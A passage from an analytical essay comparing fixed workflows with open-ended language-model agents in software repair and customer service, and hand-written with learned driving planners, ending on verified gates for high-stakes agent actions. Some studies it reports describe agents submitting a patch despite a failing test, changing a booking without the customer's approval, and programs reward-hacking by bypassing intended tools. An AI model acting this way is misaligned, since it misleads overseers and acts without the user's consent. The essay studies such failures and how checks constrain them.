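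The remaining errors can still do harm even when the average improves. Econlib describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which more scale improves the average quality of answers, but surprising errors persist, and users meet them exactly where they most need help. The result is theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect rare errors to continue but does not show how often they will happen.

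How much a model's remaining errors matter depends on what each one costs. Suppose a future model wrongly cancels one booking in every 100,000 requests. An airline with a million requests a year would make ten such mistakes. At $300 each, they would cost $3,000 a year, which might be less than the upkeep of a separate check. At $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million. This estimate assumes that errors happen at random. If a customer finds a story that persuades the model, they can repeat it and tell others, and the rate of one in 100,000 would no longer hold.

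The model's advantage also depends on whether the rule needs interpretation. Checking whether a customer booked within the last 24 hours takes a subtraction, which correct code gets right every time, so a better model can at best match its accuracy. Deciding whether an illness counts under an insurance policy takes reading and judgement, and code can do little more than require that a judgement be recorded before the cancellation goes through.

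## Do fixed workflows keep up with open-ended agents as language models improve?

If the bitter lesson holds for workflows, better language models should make a fixed order of steps unnecessary. Software repair is a good test because researchers have run the same language models in both workflows and open-ended agents on the same problems.

The problems come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. A system receives the report or request along with the project's code, and must produce a set of edits, called a patch. A patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests. The relevant subsets are SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems checked by people.

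### Repairing software in a fixed order

By 2024, many developers of software repair tools were building agents that opened files, ran commands and used each result to decide what to do next. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether any of this was necessary. Their program, also called Agentless, always follows the same steps.

1. The program shows the model a tree of the project's files and folders, and the model picks the files most likely to need changing. A text-similarity search adds more candidates.
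2. The model sees an outline of those files, with only the names of the functions and other blocks of code, and picks the ones worth reading.
3. It reads these in full and marks the places to edit.
4. It writes several candidate patches.
5. It writes several tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the unrepaired code and keeps the best one.
6. The program runs that test and the project's existing tests on the candidates, ranks them, and submits the top patch.

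Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at about $0.70 a problem. No open-source system had done better at the time, and OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of its GPT-4o and o1 models.

Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' weaker results on the models inside them. The models misused their tools, strayed from the task, and were bad at recognising misleading information. Because an agent might take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, one wrong step could spoil everything after it. These criticisms concern the models of 2024, and a better model could overcome them.

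### The workflow's lead disappears

Most of the workflow's lead disappeared with the next generation of models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 194 of the 500 problems and the open-ended agent SWE-agent solved 116. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless solved 254 and SWE-agent 245. Another agent, OpenHands, solved 265, and PatchPilot, a more elaborate workflow, solved 268. SWE-agent also had better tools by then, so the change of model doesn't account for all of its improvement.

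The workflow was still much cheaper. *PatchPilot* (2025) reports that OpenHands cost about 91% more than Agentless on SWE-bench Lite when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

There are no clean comparisons for later models. Guo and colleagues list no fixed workflow running a later Claude model. The highest workflow score they list is 64.6%, for a later version of PatchPilot that used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 69.1% for OpenAI's own agent with o3, but the two scores aren't a fair match because PatchPilot also used o4-mini, which is a smaller model. Agents have since passed 80% with newer models, but these figures don't show what Agentless would score with the same ones.

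Developers of coding tools have mostly chosen open-ended agents over fixed workflows. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine run a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, though a study of agents would be likely to find few workflows. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) gives a better clue to why developers choose agents. It describes a system for improving industrial recommender systems. The system's research component began as a workflow of reading, checking and repair. New research papers and business cases kept requiring another hand-coded branch to decide what to read or fix next, so the developers handed those decisions to the model.

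The loop had its own faults, since the agent could keep reading without ever committing to a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation after one small review comment. The developers restored a little structure by requiring the agent to submit a complete proposal first and then address only the issue blocking its approval. Permissions, budgets and output checks had stayed in ordinary code throughout.

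### How much is the code around an agent worth?

There is more evidence on the related question of how much an agent gains from an elaborate scaffold. Guo and colleagues' survey includes mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines that gives the model a few basic commands and leaves nearly everything else to it. Model vendors also publish scores from their own, more heavily engineered scaffolds. The table compares each model's SWE-bench Verified scores under mini-SWE-agent and under its vendor's scaffold. It omits GPT-5 because the survey mixes several versions of that model.

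| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Vendor's scaffold | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

Both columns describe open-ended agents, since the model chooses the next step in each. The table therefore measures how much added structure helps an agent. It doesn't test fixed workflows, so it can't show that they are becoming obsolete.

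Even as evidence about scaffolds, the shrinking gain is weaker than it looks. The gain for Claude models falls from 10.9 points to 4.1, but a system that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less room to improve. As a share of the remaining failures, the gain fell only from 23% to 18%. The reasoning setting also affects the result. In the minimal scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking on and 74.4% with medium reasoning, and using the lower score would raise the last Claude gain from 4.1 points to 6.5.

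Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark itself "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so scores around 80% may be close to the limit of what the tests can measure. Good scaffolds would get similar scores near that limit, even if one were better than another. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized a fix needs little help from a scaffold.

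Scaffolds still make a large difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where scores are further from the maximum and agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Guo and colleagues found 20 models entered with at least three different scaffolds, and the median model's best and worst scores were 13.6 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. These are public leaderboard entries with different prompts and budgets, so the scaffold's design may not account for the whole gap. Meta-Harness also gave the model much more input, with a median of 755,000 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, compared with 79,000 for a simpler scaffold that scored 62.9%.

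Results from newer models are mixed. *PatchBench* (2026) tests agents on repairing security vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost the same share of problems in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex (59.2%), as in OpenHands (58.2%), but Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% in Claude Code and only 47.9% in OpenHands. The code around the model clearly still matters, though how much depends heavily on the model and the task.

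### Adding compulsory steps to an agent

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is meant to add structure where agents are error-prone. It wraps an existing agent in a written protocol that a compiler turns into running code. The agent still decides how to do the work, but its outputs are accepted only after they pass the protocol's checks. When Li and colleagues wrapped mini-SWE-agent this way, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 77.4% to 79.8%.

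One problem concerned a login form in the web framework Django. The unwrapped agent found the right place in the code but stored a length limit as text instead of a number. Its own test run failed, but it submitted the patch anyway. XFlow accepts a submission only after a local check passes, so it rejected the same patch and returned the agent to revising. The second attempt kept the limit as a number, passed the check, and solved the problem.

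The total gain is 12 problems out of 500, a small margin for agents whose results vary from run to run. It comes from adding a gate to an open-ended agent, so it is little evidence about replacing the agent with a workflow. The rule that the agent should pass a test before submitting is also know-how, which a later model may apply without a gate to enforce it.

XFlow made more difference where the structure enforced norms. Li and colleagues also tested it on τ³-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark used for the airline example. They recorded separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it followed the company's policy. In one airline conversation, the unwrapped agent asked a customer to confirm her date of birth, took her "yes" as permission to change the name on the booking, and changed it. The final booking was right, but she had not approved the change.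 The wrapped agent asked explicitly whether to go ahead.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, XFlow raised the share of airline conversations that followed the policy from 87.8% to 93.9%, and task success from 81.6% to 85.7%. In telecom support, the agent without XFlow completed 99.1% of the tasks but followed the policy in only 63.7% of them, and XFlow raised both figures to 100%. In retail, compliance rose by 3.5 points and task success fell by 1.8. Some improvement in compliance was to be expected, because the compliance test came from the same kind of policy text that the protocol enforces. Measuring only task success in telecom would have shown a gain of 0.9 points and missed the 36-point gain in compliance.

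### Fixed sequences that beat agent loops

A direct test of fixed workflows is available only outside software repair. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built systems for 19 tasks in finance, medicine, planning and other areas. Over about six weeks, each team member wrote and tuned workflows for one to three of the tasks. The team then gave the same tools to an agent loop that chose which tool to call next. Both the workflows and the agent loop used DeepSeek-V3.1.

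The workflows were right 64% of the time on average and the loops 56%. They also cost less than half as much, at $0.70 per 100 examples against $1.66. The workflows did better on 12 tasks and worse on 7. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Workflow correct | Agent loop correct | Workflow cost per 100 | Agent loop cost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports | 75% | 32% | $0.12 | $0.95 |
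| Applying airline rules | 98% | 89% | $0.97 | $2.40 |
| Scheduling meetings in calendars | 62% | 46% | $0.46 | $0.79 |
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% | $4.75 | $7.03 |

The workflows had an advantage because people spent weeks tuning them on practice examples, while the loop received an automatically generated description of the task. Kumar and colleagues designed the comparison this way to isolate what the hand-written sequence contributes. The design suits that purpose, but it doesn't show how well a carefully tuned agent would do. Many of the loops' failures were bad tool calls, which tuning can reduce, although the team found tuning agents slow and expensive. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also well behind today's best models, and better models have been making fewer of the kinds of errors it makes in a loop.

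On some tasks, a single call to the model with no tools did better than either design. It correctly answered 93% of a set of questions about a table of penguins, compared with 63% for the workflow and 72% for the loop.

The same study also tested whether a language model could write the workflows instead of people. On eight of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a workflow and its code, then repeatedly revised them using failed cases as feedback. The best variety of these machine-written workflows averaged 76%, against 55% for the human-written ones. The 76% is inflated because the team reported the best of five rounds, as measured on the evaluation examples themselves. Some of the winning workflows were ordinary Python programs that never called a language model and instead computed answers that the designers had expected a model to reason out. Most of these programs also worked on new examples.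 Kumar and colleagues still call this "reward hacking" because the programs bypassed the tools they were meant to use, and they leave the auditing of such programs to later research.

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that seems well suited to a fixed sequence of steps. Customs officers assign every traded product a code from the Harmonized System, an international list arranged in chapters, headings and subheadings. The system's legal notes set which headings take priority. For example, a stick-on plastic film for phone screens belongs under self-adhesive plastic film, but a model asked directly often puts it under "other articles of plastics".

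The workflow extracts the product's material, form and use, retrieves about forty possible headings, and cuts these to about ten. It then loads the legal notes for the remaining headings, cuts the list to three, chooses a subheading, and gives a final ranking with quotations from the notes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model has nothing to gain by discovering these stages itself, because the tariff's structure already supplies them. They don't claim that planning by the model is bad in general.

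The workflow's first choice matched the benchmark's six-digit code for 64.2% of 632 products. Zhang and colleagues didn't run an open-ended agent with the same model, so we can't tell from this score which design is better. They cite a score of 46.8% for the best agent in an earlier test, but that agent had to get all ten digits right, which is harder.

They also asked an expert to review the 226 mismatches, with a first opinion from another language model. The expert thought the rules better supported the workflow's answer in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34. Another 83 were open to professional disagreement, and 13 had faulty data. The paper reports a corrected accuracy of about 85.8% when the 96 cases favoring the workflow and the 13 with faulty data no longer count as errors, but its own counts give 81.5%. The review covered only mismatches, so it couldn't find products on which the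 workflow and the benchmark made the same mistake.

### Training on a workflow to get a better agent

Yang and colleagues, who built Kimi-Dev at Moonshot AI and several universities, think it is a mistake to treat the two designs as rivals. An open-ended agent is hard to train because it may take dozens of steps before a test shows whether its patch works, and that one result doesn't identify the good steps. A workflow breaks the job into short exercises, and tests can score each attempted edit separately.

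They therefore first trained a language model on two roles in an Agentless-style workflow, fixing bugs and writing tests that expose them. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded a fix only if it passed the real tests, and a new test only if it failed before the correct fix and passed after it. The model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified when run inside the workflow.

Yang and colleagues then trained the model further on 5,016 records of another model working as an open-ended agent. After this training, Kimi-Dev chose its own steps and solved 48.6% of the problems in a single attempt. The workflow solved about the same share, 48.0%, when it wrote one patch and one test per problem. Its 60.4% came from writing 40 patches and 40 tests for every problem and choosing the patch that did best.

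Practice in the workflow made later training on agent records far more efficient. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the original model, which had never practised in the workflow, on the same records. It needed about 400 million tokens to reach its best single-attempt score, which the workflow-trained model matched after about 8 million. The workflow-trained model also kept making progress beyond 70 turns on a problem, whereas the original levelled off at around 50.

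The agent may also be able to solve more problems when given repeated attempts. It solved 74.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts each, while the workflow needed thirty attempts per problem to reach 73.8%. An agent's attempt can involve many more steps, though, so ten of them don't necessarily use less compute than thirty of the workflow's. Yang and colleagues say that workflows struggle when a fix requires several rounds of small revisions, whereas an agent can keep revising.

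The hand-written sequence was useful here mainly for training the agent. The finished agent no longer had to follow it, and whatever it had learned from the sequence was in the model's weights, where nobody can read it as a rule or check it.

### Which tasks suit a fixed sequence?

Fixed workflows do best on tasks whose stages are known in advance and rarely change, such as tariff classification and most airline cancellations. An open-ended agent would have to work out the order of the steps every time, and would sometimes get it wrong.

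Fixed workflows do badly when a late discovery should change an early decision. A programmer who runs a test and finds the fault in a different file has to go back and search again, and Agentless can't. The tariff workflow has the same weakness. It chose the wrong four-digit heading for 158 products, and in 35 of these cases the retrieval stage had never found the benchmark's heading, so the later stages couldn't choose it. Conversations often need backtracking too, since customers change their minds, which may be why the agent loop did slightly better in retail customer service.

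Workflows cost less to run, but the difference matters less than the cost ratios suggest. In Kumar and colleagues' retail test, the loop cost $2.28 more than the workflow per 100 requests and completed four more of them, so each extra success cost 57 cents. If a completed request saves $4 of staff time, as in the invented airline figures earlier, the loop is worth the extra cost, provided it causes no more wrongful actions than the workflow. The workflow's lower cost matters more when each task is worth only a few cents, or when the workflow is at least as accurate, as it was on the financial questions.

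A company can also divide the work between fixed workflows and an open-ended agent. For the retail task, Kumar and colleagues used a model call to route each request to one of several workflows. An airline could do the same with cancellations and refunds, and pass requests that fit no workflow to the agent. The agent would need its own gate on the booking system, or a customer could bypass the fixed sequence by phrasing a request oddly.

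None of these results comes from a formally verified workflow. The scores come from benchmark tests and answer keys, and no team relied on a model checker's proof that its workflow always obeys a stated rule. XFlow comes closest, because its compiler checks that a protocol is well formed before running it, but this doesn't prove that the agent will comply with the airline's policy. The results show how much a fixed order of steps raises or lowers performance, which is useful to know before attempting a proof.

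Such a proof would often be fairly easy, since a workflow has few stages and branches. A model checker could confirm that the tariff workflow never issues a code without first loading the legal notes. But in 102 of its 158 wrong headings, the workflow had loaded the notes and kept the benchmark's heading on its shortlist, and the language model then ranked another heading higher.

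## Do hand-written driving planners still compete with learned ones?

In most of the systems above, the steps were fixed, but a language model still carried out much of each one. Driving research comes closer to testing hand-written code that has full control. A self-driving car's planner uses the road, the surrounding traffic and the destination to decide where the car should go over the next few seconds. Engineers write some planners entirely by hand and train others as neural networks, and researchers run both kinds on the same stretches of road.

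*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used test that draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In an open-loop test, the simulated car follows the human's recorded path whatever the planner decides, and the score measures how closely the planner predicts that path. In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the planner sends it, so the planner has to cope with the consequences of even small steering errors. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive traffic) or respond to the car (reactive traffic).

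Each closed-loop scenario lasts 15 seconds and earns a score out of 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_i m_i \times \frac{5T + 5P + 4S + 2C}{16}$$

$T$ measures whether the car keeps enough time between itself and a collision, $P$ its progress, $S$ its compliance with the speed limit and $C$ its comfort, each from 0 to 1. The multipliers $m_i$ are normally 1, but one of them drops, usually to 0, if the car causes a crash, leaves the road, drives against traffic or barely moves. A car that makes 80% of the expected progress and is otherwise perfect scores 93.75, but it usually scores 0 if it also hits someone.

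The nuPlan benchmark gives the planner the true positions of nearby objects and a detailed map, so it tests decisions separately from perception. It hardly tests whether a planner can handle a wide range of tasks, because the only task is driving. That makes it an easier setting for hand-written rules than office work.

### Fifteen candidate paths

The hand-written planner that later work measures itself against is PDM-Closed, from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car in front that is more than twenty years old:

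$$\text{acceleration} = a \times \big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the car in front, and $s^*$ a safety margin. Engineers choose the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$ by hand. On an empty road the last term is zero and the car accelerates until it reaches $v_0$. When the gap shrinks to $s^*$, the last term equals 1 and the car stops accelerating, and at any smaller gap it brakes.

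With any single target speed, the car drove aggressively in some scenarios or made too little progress in others, so PDM-Closed tries several speeds at every step.

1. It searches the map for a route and takes the centre line of the lane.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidate paths, using five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the centre line, or a metre to either side).
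4. It simulates four seconds of driving along each candidate.
5. It scores the candidates for safety, progress and comfort and picks the best. If even that one would crash within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 in non-reactive traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. The best of the three existing learned planners in the comparison scored 73 and 72. The IDM formula alone also beat that planner, with 76 and 77.

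An early hybrid version also won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries. It added a learned component that improved its open-loop predictions, which the challenge graded too. In the published design, that component changes only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. Because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, the hand-written rules determined how the car drove.

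The learned planners lost largely because they were trained to predict what a human driver would do next. Dauner and colleagues built a small network of this kind that scored 86 in the open-loop test, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed, but only 50 to 54 in closed loop. In one scenario, it began extrapolating its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road.

### Learning from crashes instead of from people

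Two years later, some of the same researchers built a learned planner that caught up with the hand-written ones. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained the planner by reinforcement learning in closed loop, so it learned from the consequences of its own mistakes.

Earlier planners of this type had hand-written hints in their rewards, such as a desired speed for each moment. One learned to wait at green lights until they turned red again, because it earned a steady reward for standing at a red light. CaRL's reward is mostly the share of the route completed. Speeding and similar faults reduce the reward, and a collision ends the run.

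Removing the hints helped only when the planner learned from more experience at a time. In a second simulator, CARLA, the simple reward scored 21 and the old one scored 34 when each update used a small batch of experience. With batches four times larger, the simple reward scored 38 and the old one scored 2, because training with the old reward got stuck on a planner that barely drove. This is Sutton's argument on a small scale, since advice about how to drive helped with small batches but hurt with larger ones. The simple reward still included the rule against crashing.

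The paper reports two pairs of nuPlan scores for CaRL, and later comparisons usually list the lower pair. The standard planner trained on 500 million samples and scored 91.3 in non-reactive and 90.6 in reactive traffic, just below PDM-Closed. Jaeger and colleagues then trained another version on a billion samples, with a reward that copied the 5:5:4:2 weights in nuPlan's score. It scored 93.87 and 93.12, which they call the first win by a purely learned planner over PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. They don't recommend that reward in general, because it made the planner worse in CARLA.

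PDM-Closed was also more or less tuned to the test, which may look like cheating. It chooses its path using a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's. *MDG* (2025), which presents another learned planner, points this out and reports scores only marginally lower than PDM-Closed's without such help.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) makes a fairer comparison possible with sixteen planners built from textbook methods. They choose paths using their own cost functions rather than a copy of nuPlan's score. On Val14, the best of them samples smooth paths along the route and takes the lowest-cost one that avoids a collision.

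| Planner | Copies nuPlan's scoring? | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look's best textbook planner on Val14 | No | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| CaRL, standard | No | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Closely | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan | Yes | 93.87 | 93.12 |

The learned planner leads in each matched pair, but by no more than 1.3 points. Look set the textbook planners' weights using nuPlan's score on 84 training scenarios, so the "no" for those planners is a little generous. Replaying the human driver's path scores 93.5 in non-reactive traffic, which suggests that Val14 can no longer distinguish between the best planners.

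Speed now favours learning. CaRL takes 14 milliseconds to decide, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed, whose simulations take time.

### Hard scenarios and looser rules

PDM-Closed does worse on Test14-hard, a set of nuPlan scenarios that researchers chose because the planner fails them. Many of these failures happen because it can't change lanes and fixes its possible routes at the start, so it waits indefinitely behind a stopped vehicle.

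*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended it into a planner called RAD. RAD repeats its route search at every step, considers neighbouring lanes (including those for oncoming traffic), and gives extra credit for ending closer to the destination. When it detects a blockage, it also lowers the penalties for driving against traffic or outside the permitted area, so that the car can get round the obstacle.

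In reactive traffic, RAD scored 80.53 on Test14-hard, against 75.19 for PDM-Closed. Its lead was larger on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles, extra road users and new destinations to nuPlan scenarios, where it scored 72 against 42. The group's own learned planner, LAD, which uses a small language model, scored 70.77 on Test14-hard, the best of the purely learned planners they compared. They conclude that many scenarios labelled hard need only better manoeuvring. Test14-hard consists of scenarios where PDM-Closed failed, so adding what PDM-Closed lacks was bound to help, but RAD also beat it on the ordinary Val14 set.

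RAD isn't purely hand-written, because its candidates include typical manoeuvres extracted from human driving data. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test CaRL on these sets, so we don't know how the strongest learned planner would have done. People improved RAD the way they improve a plan library, by studying its failures and adding capabilities one at a time.

The relaxed penalties complicate any proof about such a planner. Drivers are expected to keep out of the oncoming lane, but RAD, like a human driver, may enter it to pass a parked lorry, so a requirement that it never does so would fail. The engineer would have to specify when it may, and the proof would then depend on whether RAD recognises a blockage correctly. Relaxing a penalty in a simulator is also a much smaller step than changing a safety function in cars already on the road.

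### When the other drivers behave more like people

All the reactive scores so far share a weakness because the other cars in nuPlan's reactive traffic follow the IDM formula. These cars keep to the middle of their lanes and respond only to what is directly ahead, so they never edge aside to let someone through. PDM-Closed and RAD build most of their candidate paths from the same formula, so this traffic may favor them.

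*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the most relevant of these cars with cars controlled by a model trained on real driving, then reran eight planners and the human recordings. The table shows some of the results on Test14-hard.

| Driver | Type | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 75.2 | 67.3 |
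| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replayed human driving | Recording | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Both hand-written planners lost points, while four of the five learned ones, all but RasterModel, gained. PDM-Closed also became less consistent than its rivals. It earned more than half the possible score on every core measure in 47% of scenarios, compared with 65% for Diffusion Planner. On a random set of scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed in front, but its lead over Diffusion Planner shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2.

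This is the most serious evidence against the hand-written planners. The jump in the human recordings' score suggests that the new traffic is more lifelike, since a recorded driver gets into less trouble when the other cars behave as they did that day. However, the learned traffic model and the learned planners all trained to imitate human driving, so the new traffic may suit those planners for some of the same reasons that IDM traffic suits PDM-Closed. Test14-hard also selects for PDM-Closed's failures, which puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage in any comparison. Peng and colleagues tested neither RAD nor CaRL, so it is still unknown whether lane changes and constant replanning would recover the lost points.

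### Planning with a learned system's eyes

A planner on a real road doesn't receive the true position of everything around it. Look therefore ran the sixteen textbook planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds cars that stand still, cross or approach.

The test used UniAD, a learned driving system from 2023 that turns camera images into a path. Its internal stages detect objects, forecast their movements and map the road. Look left those stages unchanged and replaced only the final planner, so each textbook planner received the same inputs as UniAD's own planner, including any errors from the earlier stages. None of the textbook planners received a detailed map, and Look did no tuning on HUGSIM.

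UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100 across 436 scenarios. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, six of them by more than two standard errors, and the other seven scored lower. The best planner, which scored 41.8, first searches for a route made of arcs that a car can drive, treating stationary objects as obstacles. It then adjusts steering and speed over the next three seconds, starting from several initial guesses, and keeps the lowest-penalty result that avoids all forecast positions of the other cars. Picking the best of sixteen overstates the result somewhat, but another planner with the same second stage scored 41.0.

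| Car added to the scenario | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner finished the route with the same information, so perception can't have been to blame. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look can't determine whether perception or planning was at fault.

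The textbook planner brought no improvement against cars that steered at it. UniAD's forecasts didn't anticipate the swerve, so the planner chose a path that was clear according to the forecast and got hit. No proof about the planner's choices would have corrected the mismatch between the forecasts and what the cars actually did.

These results show that a good hand-written planner can beat the learned one it replaces, but UniAD is an old model. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. It beat the hand-written planner on the easy and medium ones (79.8 to 71.0 and 55.6 to 48.3) but scored lower on the hard ones (30.6 to 34.8). WA-JEPA doesn't use UniAD's perception, so its lead may come from better perception, better planning or both. Some 2026 models have even higher reported scores, but on other versions of the simulator, so the results aren't strictly comparable.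 HUGSIM also doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which may help a planner that swings wide around obstacles.

### Learned plans, hand-written choice

Many of the highest scores come from planners that combine learning with hand-written rules. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scores 69.2 on its own on Test14-hard in reactive traffic, according to the published results that Look collects. When hand-written rules refine its output, it scores 82.0, ahead of both PDM-Closed and Look's own best planner. On Val14 in reactive traffic, adding the rules raises its score from 82.8 to 92.9.

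The usual arrangement keeps the last step of PDM-Closed, in which a fixed scoring function chooses among candidate paths, but changes where the candidates come from. A learned planner proposes one or more paths, and the program may add variations or hand-written candidates. The learned planner can propose a manoeuvre that nobody programmed, and the scoring function can reject it if the forecast shows a collision with another car. Rejecting a proposal does little harm, because the car takes the next-best path instead of stopping.

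Ghosh and colleagues combined their two planners this way. The hybrid scored 74 on InterPlan, two points more than RAD alone, so most of the benefit on that benchmark came from the rules. Hybrids also share PDM-Closed's advantage when their scoring function resembles nuPlan's, and PLUTO, another strong hybrid, can use PDM-Closed's scoring directly. The nuPlan-R test included no hybrid that relies on learned proposals. Its only hybrid was the PDM-Closed variant whose learned part hardly affects the driving, and that variant lost points along with PDM-Closed.

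### Could anyone verify these planners?

Karnchanachari and colleagues note that learned planners lack formal safety guarantees, which makes them hard to certify. The hand-written planners in these studies had none either. The only evidence for them is benchmark scores, and a planner that averages 92 has still failed some scenarios outright.

An engineer could at least begin to verify PDM-Closed, because its candidates, forecasts and scoring function are explicit. They would need to check what it does when every candidate scores badly. Under a score like nuPlan's, a path that stands still and a path that hits a car can both receive zero. PDM-Closed's emergency brake covers a crash expected within two seconds, but its simulations run for four. The engineer would therefore have to determine whether the planner can ever choose a path that crashes in the third second over one that waits.

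The method used for the airline assistant wouldn't apply directly to driving. The assistant had 16 possible records, but the positions and speeds of a car and everything around it vary continuously. The engineer would have to divide them into a finite number of cases or use a different kind of proof. Look's best planner would be even harder to verify, because its numerical solver may reach different answers from different starting guesses.

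In a hybrid, the engineer could verify only the code that makes the final choice, not the learned planner. The engineer might prove, for example, that the car never takes a path that crosses another car's forecast position when a clear path is among the candidates. This proof would be much smaller than one covering the whole planner, and the learned part could be improved without redoing it.

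## Can a verified check on high-stakes actions protect an agent without making it less useful?

In the hybrid driving planners, a learned model proposed paths and a short piece of hand-written code made the final choice. Engineers can divide an office agent's work in a similar way, leaving the language model free to plan, talk and look things up, and proving properties of only the few actions that can do serious harm. For the airline's assistant, these are mainly changing a booking and moving money.

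The case for such a narrow envelope assumes that serious harm can come only through a few known actions, that code can tell from the available data whether each one is allowed, and that the agent has no other way to carry them out. If these assumptions hold, the proof stays small. For cancellations it covers 16 possible records, whereas even a modest plan library can have more than $10^{100}$ routes. Engineers can also replace the language model without redoing the proof, and the agent can still attempt requests that nobody foresaw.

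Such a check doesn't have to make the agent less useful. If a forbidden cancellation would have spoiled the task anyway, blocking it loses nothing, and the agent may still find an acceptable way to finish. Let $v$ be the share of tasks that fail because the agent takes a forbidden action, and $r$ the share of those that it completes once a check stops it. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that the agent would have completed but now fails because of a false block. Then

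$$\text{change in task success} = v \times r - f.$$

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of tasks. A check blocks these violations, and the agent then completes half of those tasks within the rules, but false blocks make it fail another 3% of tasks. Counting violations as failures, the check raises the agent's success rate by 7 percentage points. If a better model breaks rules in only 4% of tasks, the same check lowers its success rate by 1 percentage point, although it still prevents the remaining violations. Whether the check makes an agent less useful therefore depends on the model, the rules and how well the agent recovers after a block.

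### Reject, take over or correct

Engineers have three main ways to deal with a forbidden action. The simplest is a gate, which tests the proposed action against a fixed rule. A rejected action never reaches the booking system, and the agent receives the reason for the rejection. The agent then has to decide what to do next, and may decide badly.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, avoids that problem by keeping a trusted substitute ready. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, says it combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

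Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item. When it finishes, a simple check runs through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correctly sorted whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting.

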